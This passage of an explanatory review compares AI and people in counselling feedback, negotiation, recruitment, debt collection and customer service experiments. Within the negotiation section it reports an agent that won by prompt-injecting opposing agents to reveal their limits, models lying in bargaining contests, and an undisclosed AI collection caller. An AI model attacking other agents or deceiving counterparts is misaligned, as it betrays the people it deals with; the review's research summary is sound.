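where *m* is the largest acceptable disadvantage in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of wrongly passing an inferior treatment to 2.5%, and the 1.28 corresponds to the 90% chance of success. With the Stockholm margin of 0.30, each group would need about 234 people. The Stockholm trial had 88 for each source of feedback, which gave it only about an even chance of success. A margin of 0.20 would require about 525 people in each group, and a stricter margin makes sense when the comparison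 is with a whole course of therapy and not just comments on homework.

The Stockholm researchers plan a larger study to test whether AI feedback is fully equivalent to a therapist's. They are interested in having AI draft the feedback and a psychologist approve it, which could let each psychologist help more patients. A positive result would show that AI can do part of a therapist's work under supervision, but not that it can replace individual therapy.

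Even a group of 525 people would be too small to measure rare harms. If none of them had a serious incident, the true risk could still be as high as about 0.6%, so health services would have to track far more users after the trial. During the trial, both groups should have the same crisis team on call, and the researchers should publish how often each group needed it. If an AI system reduced symptoms as much as therapists did, but its users needed the crisis team twice as often, it would not be doing the whole of a counsellor's job.

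## Can AI negotiate as well as people?

Unlike a counsellor and a client, who both want the client to recover, a buyer and a seller want different prices, but both lose if they fail to agree on one. Negotiators therefore have to work out what the other side would accept, press for a good deal, and keep the other side willing to talk. Researchers can score the results exactly by deciding beforehand what each possible deal is worth to each party.

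### The price range, the pie and the other side's satisfaction

A reservation price is the least a seller will accept or the most a buyer will pay. It depends on each side's alternatives. For example, a seller who already has an offer of $225,000 has no reason to accept less from anyone else. The zone of possible agreement is the range of prices between the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, there is no such zone, and both sides should walk away.

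In *LLM Rationalis*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) studied the sale of a house with an asking price of $240,000. The seller valued it at $225,000 and the buyer at $235,000, and neither knew the other's figure. The zone of possible agreement was therefore $10,000 wide. The seller gains the amount by which the price exceeds $225,000, and the buyer gains the amount by which it falls below $235,000. These gains always add up to $10,000, a total that negotiators call the pie.

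The researchers took their human results from an earlier experiment and had four OpenAI models each negotiate 100 times, with the same model playing both buyer and seller.

| Who negotiated | Median price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | $3,500 | $6,500 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $1,300 | $8,700 |
| GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $0 | $10,000 |

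People typically split the gains from a deal evenly. AI buyers opened at $225,000, the seller's minimum, which Shah and colleagues treat as a failure to judge the situation, but a low opening offer helps a buyer. The AI sellers made worse mistakes. They gave in, and they often revealed their minimum after being told not to. Each model was bargaining with itself, so its losses as a seller were its gains as a buyer, and these prices don't show how it would have done against a person.

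Shah and colleagues concluded that better models were no better at negotiating, but the four models they tested were all small and are now old. Later experiments contradict their conclusion.

When price is the only issue, negotiators can only claim value, competing for shares of a fixed pie. With several issues, they can also create value by making the pie bigger. Suppose a job candidate would give up $4,000 to start a month later, and the delay would cost the employer $1,000. If they agree on the later date and cut the salary by $2,500, each ends up $1,500 better off. They will miss this trade unless somebody brings up the start date and says honestly how much it matters. Creating value therefore takes curiosity and some openness, but openness can make it harder to claim value because the other side may exploit what it learns.

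Researchers also measure how satisfied the counterpart is with the negotiation, because people may deal with each other again. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) cites earlier research in which negotiators who felt better about one negotiation got better financial results in the next.

### GPT-5 against business students

The best test of a strong model against trained people took place at an American business school. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), students at the end of MBA negotiation courses bargained by text with GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model. In some sessions, planning software made GPT-5 track what the other side seemed to want and set goals for each round.

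In the first exercise, students sold a property to GPT-5. Across the 68 sessions in the main analysis, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the pie, leaving the students 39.7%. That split would put the price of the house in the earlier example at about $229,000. GPT-5's lead was statistically significant with or without the planning software.

However, GPT-5 was always the buyer, and part of its lead could have come from an advantage in that role. The researchers did not have students buy the same property from one another, so we don't know how well a skilled human buyer would have done against these sellers.

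The second exercise, a negotiation over several terms of a job offer, avoided this problem by assigning the roles at random. The students had also just had a lesson on this kind of negotiation. They took 53.8% of the pie, against 46.2% for GPT-5 with its planning software. Chance could explain the difference, but 40 sessions are too few to show that the two sides are equally good. Zhu and colleagues conclude that training did not enable the students to outperform GPT-5, but GPT-5 did not outperform the students either.

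A third exercise measured how much value negotiators created together. Twenty-three pairs of students negotiated another job offer, and each AI model negotiated it with a copy of itself.

| Negotiators | Share of the largest possible pie | With planning software |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of students | 87.4% | – |
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| Grok 3 | 85.4% | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
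| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |

GPT-5 did reliably better than the students. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did reliably worse without the planning software, but no model did reliably worse with it. Skill therefore varied between models, and a fairly simple addition changed some models' results more than a year's progress might. But communication may be unusually easy between two copies of one model, so GPT-5's 96% doesn't show that it would create as much value with a person who was guarded or confused.

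The participants were also students rather than professionals. Zhu and colleagues cite research suggesting that students with this much training do about as well as professional negotiators, but these students were bargaining for course credit and a chance in a lottery, not for their living. *Brave new procurement deals* (Herold, Heller and colleagues, 2025) tested professional negotiators against a buyer based on ChatGPT. The AI got better terms when it was told to compete, but the negotiators trusted it more and were keener to deal with it again when it was told to collaborate. The study compared these two ways of instructing the AI and did not compare the AI with a human buyer.

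There still seems to be no experiment in which a frontier model and experienced professional negotiators do the same job with the same kind of people, as a model and professional canvassers did in the donation contest.

### One game for people, chatbots and a calculating program

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study partly from Google DeepMind, compared people and AI in a trading game with identical rules. Groups of three traded coloured chips. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player had a private value for every other colour, between $0.10 and $1.00. If Ana values a blue chip at $0.20 and Ben values it at $0.90, she can sell it to him for one green chip. She gains $0.30 and he gains $0.40.

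The 216 human participants received their gains in real money. The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with groups of GPT-4o, groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro and groups of "Bayesian agents". These agents were programs written for this game that worked out the other players' values from the trades those players accepted or refused.

In the three-colour version, GPT-4o groups achieved 62% of the largest possible joint gain and human groups 59%, a negligible difference. Across all versions, Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 42–45% and the Bayesian agents 74–80%.

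People and GPT-4o reached similar totals but traded very differently. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, and several said afterwards that they had tried to be fair. GPT-4o often offered more chips than it requested. Other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted these offers, but it missed better trades later because it had traded early on poor terms.

The Bayesian agents asked for a lot and met frequent refusals. This can still be the best policy, because each agent chose the trade with the highest expected gain:

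expected gain = chance of acceptance × gain if accepted

A greedy offer with a 40% chance of gaining $2.00 is worth $0.80 on average, while a generous offer with a 90% chance of gaining $0.70 is worth $0.63. A refusal did little harm in this game, since nobody could take offence and leave.

Qian and colleagues never mixed the groups, so GPT-4o faced only opponents as generous as itself. People who noticed its generosity might have taken advantage of it. The players could not talk to each other, which removed most of the interpersonal side of negotiation. The game isolates the calculation involved in bargaining, and a program with no social ability beat people comfortably at that. But its designers had built it around the game's exact rules, and no such program exists for a typical business deal.

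### How people treat an AI opponent

People may also bargain differently when they know that the other side is a machine. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) tested this at the University of Osaka with GPT-5.4 and 78 participants, mostly students. In each of ten rounds, two players divided 100 points. The first player proposed a split. The second could refuse it and make a counteroffer, and the first could refuse that and make a final offer. Each delay cut the first player's points to 60% of their value and the second player's to 40%.

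Economists solve such a game by working backward from the last stage. In that stage, the first player could demand all 100 points, which by then would be worth 0.6 × 0.6 × 100 = 36. In the second stage, the second player would have to offer 60 points to match that, because 0.6 × 60 = 36. The second player would keep the other 40, worth 0.4 × 40 = 16. If both players cared only about their own points, the first player would therefore open by offering 16, and the second would accept.

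Almost nobody chose the selfish solution. People offered an average of 41.7 points to other people and 38.2 to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 offered exactly 40 in 253 of its 260 turns as first player, which is much closer to what people usually offer than to the selfish solution.

People were no more likely to reject an unequal offer from AI than one from a person. They accepted 86.0% of offers below 50 points from GPT-5.4 and 85.3% from people. In another condition, participants learned that their own payment might depend on an AI's earnings, so they could infer that another person might benefit from the AI they faced. These participants accepted 97.6% of the AI's unequal offers, but their own offers to it were not reliably higher.

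That last condition most resembles business, where an AI negotiator always works for somebody. Its results suggest that a firm using AI would get slightly less generous opening offers but few refusals out of spite. The sample was small and there was no conversation, so the results are weak evidence of how people would respond to an AI that argued its case.

Fu and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which many participants preferred a human opponent to a machine, even when it cost them money. This is better evidence of a preference for humans than a survey would be, but the study predates ChatGPT's wide use.

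They also summarise *Haggling with a bot* (2026), in which Chen and Huang had people play retailers and negotiate wholesale prices and quantities with AI suppliers. In most conditions, the deals resembled those that people make with each other. The AI suppliers won higher prices when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers. The format also affected the outcome in the persuasion experiments, but here AI gained its advantage without free conversation. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, add that the AI suppliers behaved stably only after being told the minimum profit to accept. A firm that used them would still need someone who could set that minimum.

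### Warmth and toughness between machines

In most research on AI negotiation, AIs bargain with each other, because thousands of such negotiations can run overnight. The largest example is a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues analysed about 120,000 of its negotiations in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), and the version published in 2026 covers more than 180,000. Entrants wrote instructions for an AI agent, which then negotiated with the other entrants' agents over a rental contract, a job offer and the price of a chair. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the agents differed only in their instructions.

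Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that agents instructed to be warm reached more deals and left their counterparts more satisfied, although many entrants had assumed that a ruthless agent would win. When the warm agents did reach a deal, however, they claimed less of its value than agents instructed to be dominant.

Warm agents can earn more overall, despite the weaker terms, by reaching more deals. For example, a warm agent that reaches a deal 80% of the time and gains 45 points from each would average 36 points per negotiation, while a cold one that reaches a deal 60% of the time and gains 55 would average 33. In the rental and job negotiations, warm agents did earn more overall. Jared Curhan, who helped run the competition, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has such poor alternatives that it will put up with rudeness.

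The overall winner's instructions made it write out its goals, limits and possible trade-offs before making an offer, as negotiation teachers advise people to do. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and outranked 99% of agents for creating value, 93% for claiming it and 97% for the counterpart's satisfaction.

Vaccaro and Curhan argue that people find it hard to be empathetic and assertive at the same time, and that their mood carries over from one negotiation to the next. An AI agent can follow instructions to be both, and can start each negotiation afresh. If so, AI may have an advantage in balancing empathy and assertiveness, which experts have long considered central to negotiating skill. But it is unknown whether an opponent who was always very warm and very firm would impress people or merely seem strange.

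Other tactics from the competition would fail against people. The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, text that another AI system mistakes for an instruction, to make its opponents reveal their limits, which a human seller would have declined to do. That agent ranked in the bottom 4% of the competition for its counterparts' satisfaction. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) also reports that AI agents won low prices through odd moves that would probably stall with a human seller.

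People may be able to exploit weaknesses in AI. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), all 13 language models tested gained less when the other side's messages contained cues such as friendliness or pressure. Friendly messages led them to concede too much. A charming human negotiator might do well against such a model, although the experiment did not test this.

For these reasons, Vaccaro and Curhan recommend treating contests between AI agents as informative about human negotiation but not as a substitute for it. As a modest check, the MIT competition also had people negotiate with the agents. By the time of the earlier analysis, 259 people had completed 1,550 negotiations, and their satisfaction ratings correlated moderately (0.54) with those of AI counterparts. Agents that satisfied AI counterparts therefore tended to satisfy people too, but the correlation doesn't show whether they got better deals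 than a person would have.

### How close AI comes to the best possible deal

Liang and Xu compared AI with a theoretical optimum, so they didn't need human opponents. A buyer and a seller negotiated a quantity and a payment, but only the buyer knew how strong demand was. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba played both sides in 9,840 negotiations. The researchers calculated the largest joint profit available and how perfectly rational players would have bargained.

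The models reached a deal 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the largest joint profit, before accounting for delay. But they took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 for perfectly rational players. Because the game reduced profits with each round, the delay cost 21–34% of the largest joint profit. How much this matters in practice depends on whether extra rounds lose much value. Two AI agents can exchange offers in seconds, and Liang and Xu regard the penalty as a stress test.

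The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6% and the strongest in none. This undermines the earlier claim, based on small models, that better models do not negotiate better.

Ability was a less reliable predictor of how the buyer and seller divided the profit. When models bargained with copies of themselves, buyers took an average of 40% of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen's high figure could reflect good buying or bad selling. Bad selling seems more likely, because Qwen's strongest model kept only 27% of the profit when it sold to other companies' models.

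Instructions mattered even more. Of the variation in the split that the experiment could explain, 90% came from how much the researchers told the agents they would lose by delaying. A company could change that instruction by rewriting one sentence. A result such as "GPT-5 took 60% of the pie" therefore describes a model with particular instructions in a particular role, and may not hold for the same model with other instructions or in another role.

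### Bad deals that nobody notices

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested AI negotiators with real goods. Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to sell or buy, and each employee's agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings and haggled without consulting the employees. In the version whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods in person. The purchases included 19 ping-pong balls and a snowboard identical to one the buyer already owned.

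The company also ran three parallel markets whose deals were never carried out. In two of them, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are large given the median price of $12. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

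The people with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't notice their disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The zone of possible agreement helps explain this. An owner who would have taken $30 for the bike is pleased with $38, because the owner sees the price but not how much more the buyer would have paid. Clients of human agents have the same problem, and people who supervise AI systems may too. Customers' satisfaction is therefore poor evidence of how well an AI negotiated for them.

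Employees who told their agents to bargain aggressively got no reliable benefit. Instructions had a strong effect in Liang and Xu's experiment, but those instructions told the agent exactly what delay would cost, which is more specific than telling it to be tough. *Project Deal* was also small, its participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and it had no human negotiators for comparison, so nobody knows what the bike's owner could have got for it in person. Opus 4.5, the stronger negotiator in *Project Deal*, was one of the models that created less value than pairs of business students.

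### Reputation, repeated dealing and meeting in person

There is less evidence against a human advantage in negotiation than in persuasion. GPT-5 beat trained students on price in one role, and neither side clearly won when they negotiated over several issues. These results give reason to doubt that people are reliably better at a single negotiation by text, but they don't show that AI matches professionals.

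Nearly all these experiments also involve one-off deals, which reward behaviour that could hurt a negotiator in a longer relationship. In the *PieArena* contests between models, AI judges looked for lies and scored each model's reputation. The lie rate was about 11% for Grok 4 and 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to take a larger share of the deal's value, and those with better reputations tended to take less. A supplier who discovers a lie can charge more next year or refuse to deal, but these contests ended before anyone could retaliate.

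People who have dealt with each other for years may be able to settle a dispute with a phone call because each remembers a past favour. An AI agent with a good memory might learn to do the same, but its owner might replace it with a new model that the other side has no reason to trust. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) studies repeated negotiations in which agents keep track of trust, but all the negotiators are AI.

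None of these experiments tested AI in a face-to-face negotiation. A person negotiating face to face can notice a hesitation, suggest a break or take a colleague aside, but can also reveal more than they intend. Human negotiators may well do better in person than by text, but their opponents may too, so it isn't obvious who would gain.

There is still little evidence from real markets. The AEA RCT Registry entry *AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes a field experiment designed to test whether AI helps buyers get lower prices, using 2,000 contacts with real sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace. Because the buyers are human, lower prices would show that AI can help people negotiate, but not that it can replace them.

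## Do the results hold in real jobs and lasting relationships?

Several companies have used AI to deal with job applicants, late payers and unhappy customers, and measured the results. These people had something at stake, and nobody had paid them to talk. The trials compared AI with the companies' ordinary staff, so they show whether it can match typical workers, not the best in a profession.

### Job interviews by voice

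*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) studied a recruitment firm that hires for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. About 70,000 applicants were randomly assigned to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The AI introduced itself as an AI and followed the same list of topics as the recruiters, and both could tailor their follow-up questions. Human recruiters then reviewed each interview alongside a test of language and analytical skills, and decided who got an offer.

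Applicants in the AI group were 12% more likely to receive an offer than those in the human group (9.73% compared with 8.70%), although the firm's recruiters had predicted that AI would do worse. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to still have it after a month.

The later outcomes matter because recruiters knew which interviews they had conducted themselves, and may have been more lenient about the others. If leniency had let in weaker candidates, a smaller share of offers should have led to a start. But starts rose 18% while offers rose 12%, so each offer was about 5% more likely to lead to a start (1.18/1.12 ≈ 1.05). Jabarian and Henkel add in the 2026 revision of their paper that the people hired were no less productive.

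They attribute the result mainly to consistency. When many recruiters each run interviews in their own way, some of the apparent difference between two applicants comes from their interviewers. The AI varied its interviews less but still responded to what applicants said. 42% of its interviews met the standard for a comprehensive interview, compared with 39% of the recruiters' interviews.

Human interviewers kept some advantages. Applicants found the AI less natural to talk to, 5% ended the interview because they did not want to speak to an AI, and 7% of the AI interviews had technical problems. Recruiters also took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. But overall satisfaction was almost identical in the two groups, and applicants interviewed by AI reported gender discrimination less often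 (3.30% against 5.98%).

Of the applicants who had a choice, 78% chose to be interviewed by AI. Their choices are better evidence about the preference claim than survey answers, since a job depended on the interview. But many may have chosen the AI because it could offer an earlier appointment. Those who chose it also had lower test scores, and perhaps expected a machine to judge them less harshly.

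The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cautions that the experiment covered only one provider, one labour market and one kind of job. The interviews were also structured, and a person made every decision. Those interviews differ from the work of an executive recruiter trying to persuade someone to leave a job they like.

### Calls to people who owe money

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that people did much better than AI at collecting debts for a Chinese consumer lender, which used both to call late borrowers. The AI sorted borrowers' replies into seven types and answered from a script, in a voice easily recognised as synthetic.

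The lender randomly assigned some overdue debts to AI for the first four days of calls and then to people, and others to human callers throughout. On the first day, AI collected 9 percentage points less of the overdue amount than human callers did, and by the fourth day the gap was 12 points. Once people took over, the gap narrowed to 2 points within five days and 0.8 points after a month, but it was still 0.7 points after a year. Borrowers who had first heard from AI were also 1 to 2 points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 monthly payments.

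In a second comparison, Choi and colleagues looked at debts with just over or just under 300 yuan (about $42) left to repay. The lender left nearly all debts at or below that amount to AI, while people took over larger ones by the sixth day. AI was 9 points behind after a month and still about 5 points behind after a year.

Some of the gap arose because human callers rang more often and, for part of the period, were much more likely to call borrowers' parents or colleagues. But AI did badly even on the first day of calls, when neither humans nor AI normally contacted anyone but the borrower.

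The lasting damage is harder to explain. Borrowers who first heard from an inexperienced human caller, or whose first call came on a weekend, also paid less at first, but they caught up within days. Choi and colleagues think this may mean that contact from AI is uniquely harmful. But even the less effective human calls worked far better than the AI's, so a human caller as ineffective as the AI might have done as much harm.

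### Promises to people and to machines

Human and AI callers both tried to get borrowers to promise to pay. On the first call they answered, borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to make that promise to the AI than to a human. Those who did promise the AI were also 20 points less likely to have paid by the end of the day than those who promised a human.

People keep promises partly because breaking them feels bad. Choi and colleagues cite research suggesting two reasons it might feel less bad when the promise is to a machine. People don't generally think they owe machines moral duties, and they mind less if a machine sees them do something wrong than if a person does. A borrower who says "I'll pay tonight" and doesn't may not feel they have let anyone down if the caller was a program.

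The data fit this account. Among borrowers who spoke to a human, those who promised to pay were 25 percentage points more likely to pay that day than those who did not promise. Among borrowers who spoke to AI, the difference was 13 points. However, borrowers chose whether to promise, so those who did may have differed from those who did not.

Part of this contrast comes from the AI's mistakes in recording promises. A research assistant checked 200 transcripts and found a real promise in 84 of the 100 calls where the AI had recorded one, and in 5 of the 100 where it had not. If *D* is the true difference in repayment between people who promised and people who did not, the recorded difference is

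(0.84 − 0.05) × D = 0.79D

Setting this equal to 13 gives a *D* of about 16 points, still well below 25, so mislabelling explains only some of the gap. Human callers had reason to label promises accurately, since they lost 300 yuan in pay for each false one.

If promises to machines are weaker because there is nobody to let down, AI should do better when borrowers think it is a person. *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports two randomised experiments on loan collection in which the AI did not disclose that it was AI. It displayed the emotions the job required more accurately than human staff did, and outperformed them by 49–94% when the emotion suited the situation. Choi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, on loan renewals, in which AI callers matched proficient staff but were about 80% less successful if they began by saying that they were AI.

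These systems also differed in quality, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of disclosure. Choi and colleagues' main results come from debts that fell due in 2021 and 2022, before fluent language models were common. Their AI caller followed a script in a robotic voice and may have failed because it was bad at conversation. Its calls averaged 28 seconds, against 47 for human callers, although borrowers were no quicker to hang up on it than on a human in the first ten seconds.

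The promise effect doesn't fit neatly under either the performance claim or the preference claim. Humans got better results, as the performance claim predicts, but possibly because they are human, not because they did anything better. That advantage could last however much AI's conversation improves, as long as people know when they are talking to a machine and still feel they owe it nothing.

### Customers with complaints

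In August 2024, the Chinese company Alibaba tested an AI system on its shopping site Taobao. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 680,676 chats handled by 647 customer service workers. Some randomly chosen workers supervised an AI that dealt with simple, standardised problems, and they took over when necessary. The others handled every chat themselves.

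For the problems that suited AI, chats were 16.8% shorter under the new arrangement. Customers were no more likely to come back within a week about the same issue, but their ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The table compares the AI's chats with similar ones that people handled from start to finish.

| How the chat went | Share of AI's chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
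|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | No reliable difference | −0.86 |
| Worker chose to step in | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 pp (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Software called a worker to a technical problem | 44.1% | +19.1% | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Software called a worker to an upset customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6.0 pp | −0.93 |

When AI finished a chat without a human, it apparently solved problems about as well as people did and much faster, yet customers liked it less. Wang and colleagues suspect its communication style was the reason. People rating written sympathy had favoured AI, but they were not customers trying to get a problem solved. Only 17% of chats received a rating, and the AI is now more than two years old.

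The last row shows people doing badly too. Workers who took over from AI after a customer had become upset sent fewer messages and made less effort to find out what was wrong or offer a solution, though their messages were no less empathetic than in other chats. Wang and colleagues think the workers saw little chance of saving the conversation, which had usually been going badly for some time. Companies often plan to keep people in reserve for difficult emotional moments, but this may fail if AI has caused the difficulty and people arrive late.

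Other trials gave the AI to the workers. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 support agents at a software company as the company gradually introduced an assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved by 30%, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their conversations fell a little.

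Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that customers became more polite and asked for a supervisor less often. Weaker agents began to write more like the strongest ones. Agents kept some of their gains when the assistant was temporarily unavailable, so they had evidently learned something from it. The assistant ran on GPT-3, which is much worse at sustaining a conversation than current models.

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, found a similar pattern on Taobao, where Alibaba randomly gave some workers an AI assistant in early 2024. Average ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, and repeat contacts did not change. But the workers whose previous ratings were in the top fifth received lower ratings and more repeat contacts. They used the assistant less than others did, so blind reliance on it is an unlikely cause. When they used it, they spent more time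 in other chats and replied more slowly.

These two experiments suggest that part of being good with customers lies in the words workers use, which a program can learn and pass on. The best workers seem to have done something else as well, perhaps just staying with one customer until the problem was solved. The experiments don't show whether AI could replace the workers.

### A sales trial run by the seller

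Field evidence on selling is more favourable to AI but less trustworthy. In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) tested Javo, a sales chatbot made by Tannenbaum's own company, on 20 websites whose staff already answered live chats. Javo disclosed that it was an AI. Of the visitors who exchanged messages with it, 11.26% went on to buy, book or make a serious enquiry, compared with 11.20% of those who messaged the staff. Javo cost 1.8% as much per conversation as the staff.

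If the figures are right, disclosure no longer ruins a sale as it did in the loan renewal experiment. But the trial randomised all visitors to the websites, and this comparison includes only those who sent a message. Javo greeted people who lingered on a page, while the staff's chat window worked as it always had, so the two may have attracted different customers. The paper also gives two different margins, 7% and 10%, for how much worse Javo could be and still count as no worse than the staff.

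Tannenbaum cites a test with simulated customers in which the best of 15 language models matched junior and intermediate Chinese salespeople but not experts. This is some evidence that expert salespeople still outperform AI.

### Deming's case for knowing particular people

Most of the conversations in these trials were between strangers. A Taobao customer gets whichever worker the system assigns, and the Chinese lender normally passed an unpaid debt to a different caller every day. But Deming's 2026 argument for a lasting human edge is about what happens when people get to know each other.

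Deming accepts that AI already reads emotions in faces better than people do. He considers that skill necessary for teamwork but far from sufficient. In his account, people's advantage is in learning about particular individuals from very little evidence, and in helping those individuals understand them in return. A program can learn a task once and repeat it millions of times, which spreads the effort of learning over many uses, but knowing one colleague well helps little in getting to know the next.

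Deming's evidence that this matters at work includes an experiment that repeatedly assigned people to new teams at random. Some people's teams did better than expected, whoever else was in them. Being a "team player" in this sense mattered about as much as IQ and was unrelated to it, but people who were better team players tended to score higher on a test of reading emotions from people's eyes. This complicates Deming's argument, because the social ability that predicted good teamwork is close to the one where he concedes that AI is ahead. However, an AI that scores high on such a test may not use the ability well in a team.

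Deming then cites several studies in which language models did worse than people. In one, Omar Shaikh and colleagues (2025) compared logs of conversations between people with logs of conversations between people and AI. The models were three times less likely than people to ask for clarification and sixteen times less likely to make a follow-up request. If a manager asked for "the report" and there were two, a model would be more likely than a colleague to pick one and start work without asking which. In the logs, early failures of this kind predicted later breakdowns in communication.

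Junqi Wang and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 and people on inverse planning, which means using someone's actions to infer what they want. For example, someone looking for lunch walks around a car park where she can see only the nearest food truck. She passes a Korean truck, goes on to find a Lebanese one, then walks back and eats at the Korean one. You can infer that she prefers Korean food to Lebanese, and that she was hoping for something else, such as a Mexican truck that wasn't there that day, because otherwise she would have stopped at the first truck. GPT-4 was as good as people at naming the favourite truck, but much worse at working out the full order of preference, especially when a truck was missing.

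The same researchers also tested the reverse, asking participants to move in a way that would reveal their own preference. For example, someone who prefers restaurant A can show a companion this early by taking one step away from restaurant B before heading to A. According to Deming, 60% of people chose subtle signals like this, compared with 9% for GPT-4, which usually took the direct route. In another game he describes, people got better at predicting a player as they watched more rounds, and they used what they had learned when the player moved to a new game, but language models did neither.

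Knowing a whole group is harder still. Ten people form 10 × 9/2 = 45 pairs. If each pair either is or isn't connected, there are 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, possible networks. Isaac Davis and colleagues (2026) found that people could work out friendships and hierarchy in a small group after watching a handful of interactions. They did this by assuming, for example, that advice usually flows from mentor to mentee, which rules out most of the possibilities. But a machine faces the same number of possible networks, and the arithmetic doesn't show that it couldn't make the same assumptions.

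### Whether newer models have caught up

The inverse-planning results come from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Deming acknowledges that current models may already do better but says he could find no recent research testing models of GPT-5's generation on such tasks, so the size of the gap today is unknown. Treating the 9% figure as a fact about AI in general would repeat the mistake of generalizing from the failures of early chatbots.

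Chatbots' tendency to ask few questions looks especially open to change, because it may reflect how companies trained them. They usually answer a request even when it would be better to ask a question first. The AI interviewer in the Philippines was told to ask questions, and it drew out more information relevant to hiring than recruiters did. Tannenbaum reports that Javo, which learned from 4.6 million commercial conversations, converted 21.6% more of the visitors who messaged it than GPT-5.2, a general model with the same tools and instructions. Neither result shows that AI can detect when it has misunderstood someone, which is the harder part of asking for clarification.

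Deming expects people to eventually lose their absolute advantage over AI in many social tasks. But he claims they will keep a comparative advantage, as defined in his model of trading tasks, because they need much less evidence than AI does to learn about one another. This is a weaker claim than saying that people perform better than AI, because a comparative advantage doesn't require better results.

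### Leading people and leading AI agents

In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) offer a different reason to think social skill will keep its value. They had 249 people lead teams through puzzles, such as diagnosing a faulty machine. Each leader had three followers, and each member of the team held clues the others lacked, so the leader had to draw out the clues and combine them. Each of the 249 led six teams of people and also completed a matching set of puzzles with AI followers.

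People who led humans well also tended to lead AI well. The raw correlation between the two scores was 0.67. Since a few puzzles measure anyone's ability imperfectly, and chance errors make two scores look less related than the underlying abilities are, the researchers adjusted for this with a standard correction:

corrected correlation = raw correlation / √(R₁ × R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two tests, where 0 is pure noise and 1 is perfect measurement. The corrected figure was 0.81, which implies a typical reliability of about 0.83 (0.67/0.81).

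Some of the link between managing people well and managing AI agents well reflects skill at puzzles or fast typing. After the researchers adjusted for such skills, the corrected correlation fell to 0.69 (confidence interval 0.57 to 0.81). Deming describes the two as nearly the same skill, a somewhat stronger claim than these results support. Both tests used the same kind of puzzle, and nobody has yet checked whether scores on the AI version predict success as a manager in a real job.

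Good leaders of both human and AI teams asked more questions and had more back-and-forth with their teams, while the number of words they wrote made no difference. But expressing positive emotion was linked to success only in human teams. Skill at reading emotions correlated slightly more with success in leading people (0.45) than in leading AI (0.37), although chance could explain that difference. The overlap between leading people and leading AI therefore seems to lie mostly in drawing out and combining information, and less in warmth.

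AI played only followers in this experiment, so the result doesn't show whether AI could lead people, or lead other AI agents better than a person would. The result does suggest that someone who is good at running a team will start out better at directing AI. Social skill would then be useful even where AI does the work, as long as companies want people to direct it.

AI can also be a partner. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, had people make advertisements with either another person or AI. Those who worked with AI produced 50% more advertisements per worker and wrote better text, but human pairs made better images. Any difficulty in coordinating with AI evidently did not leave these people worse off than they would have been with a colleague, at least for short pieces of writing.

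### Voice, presence and time

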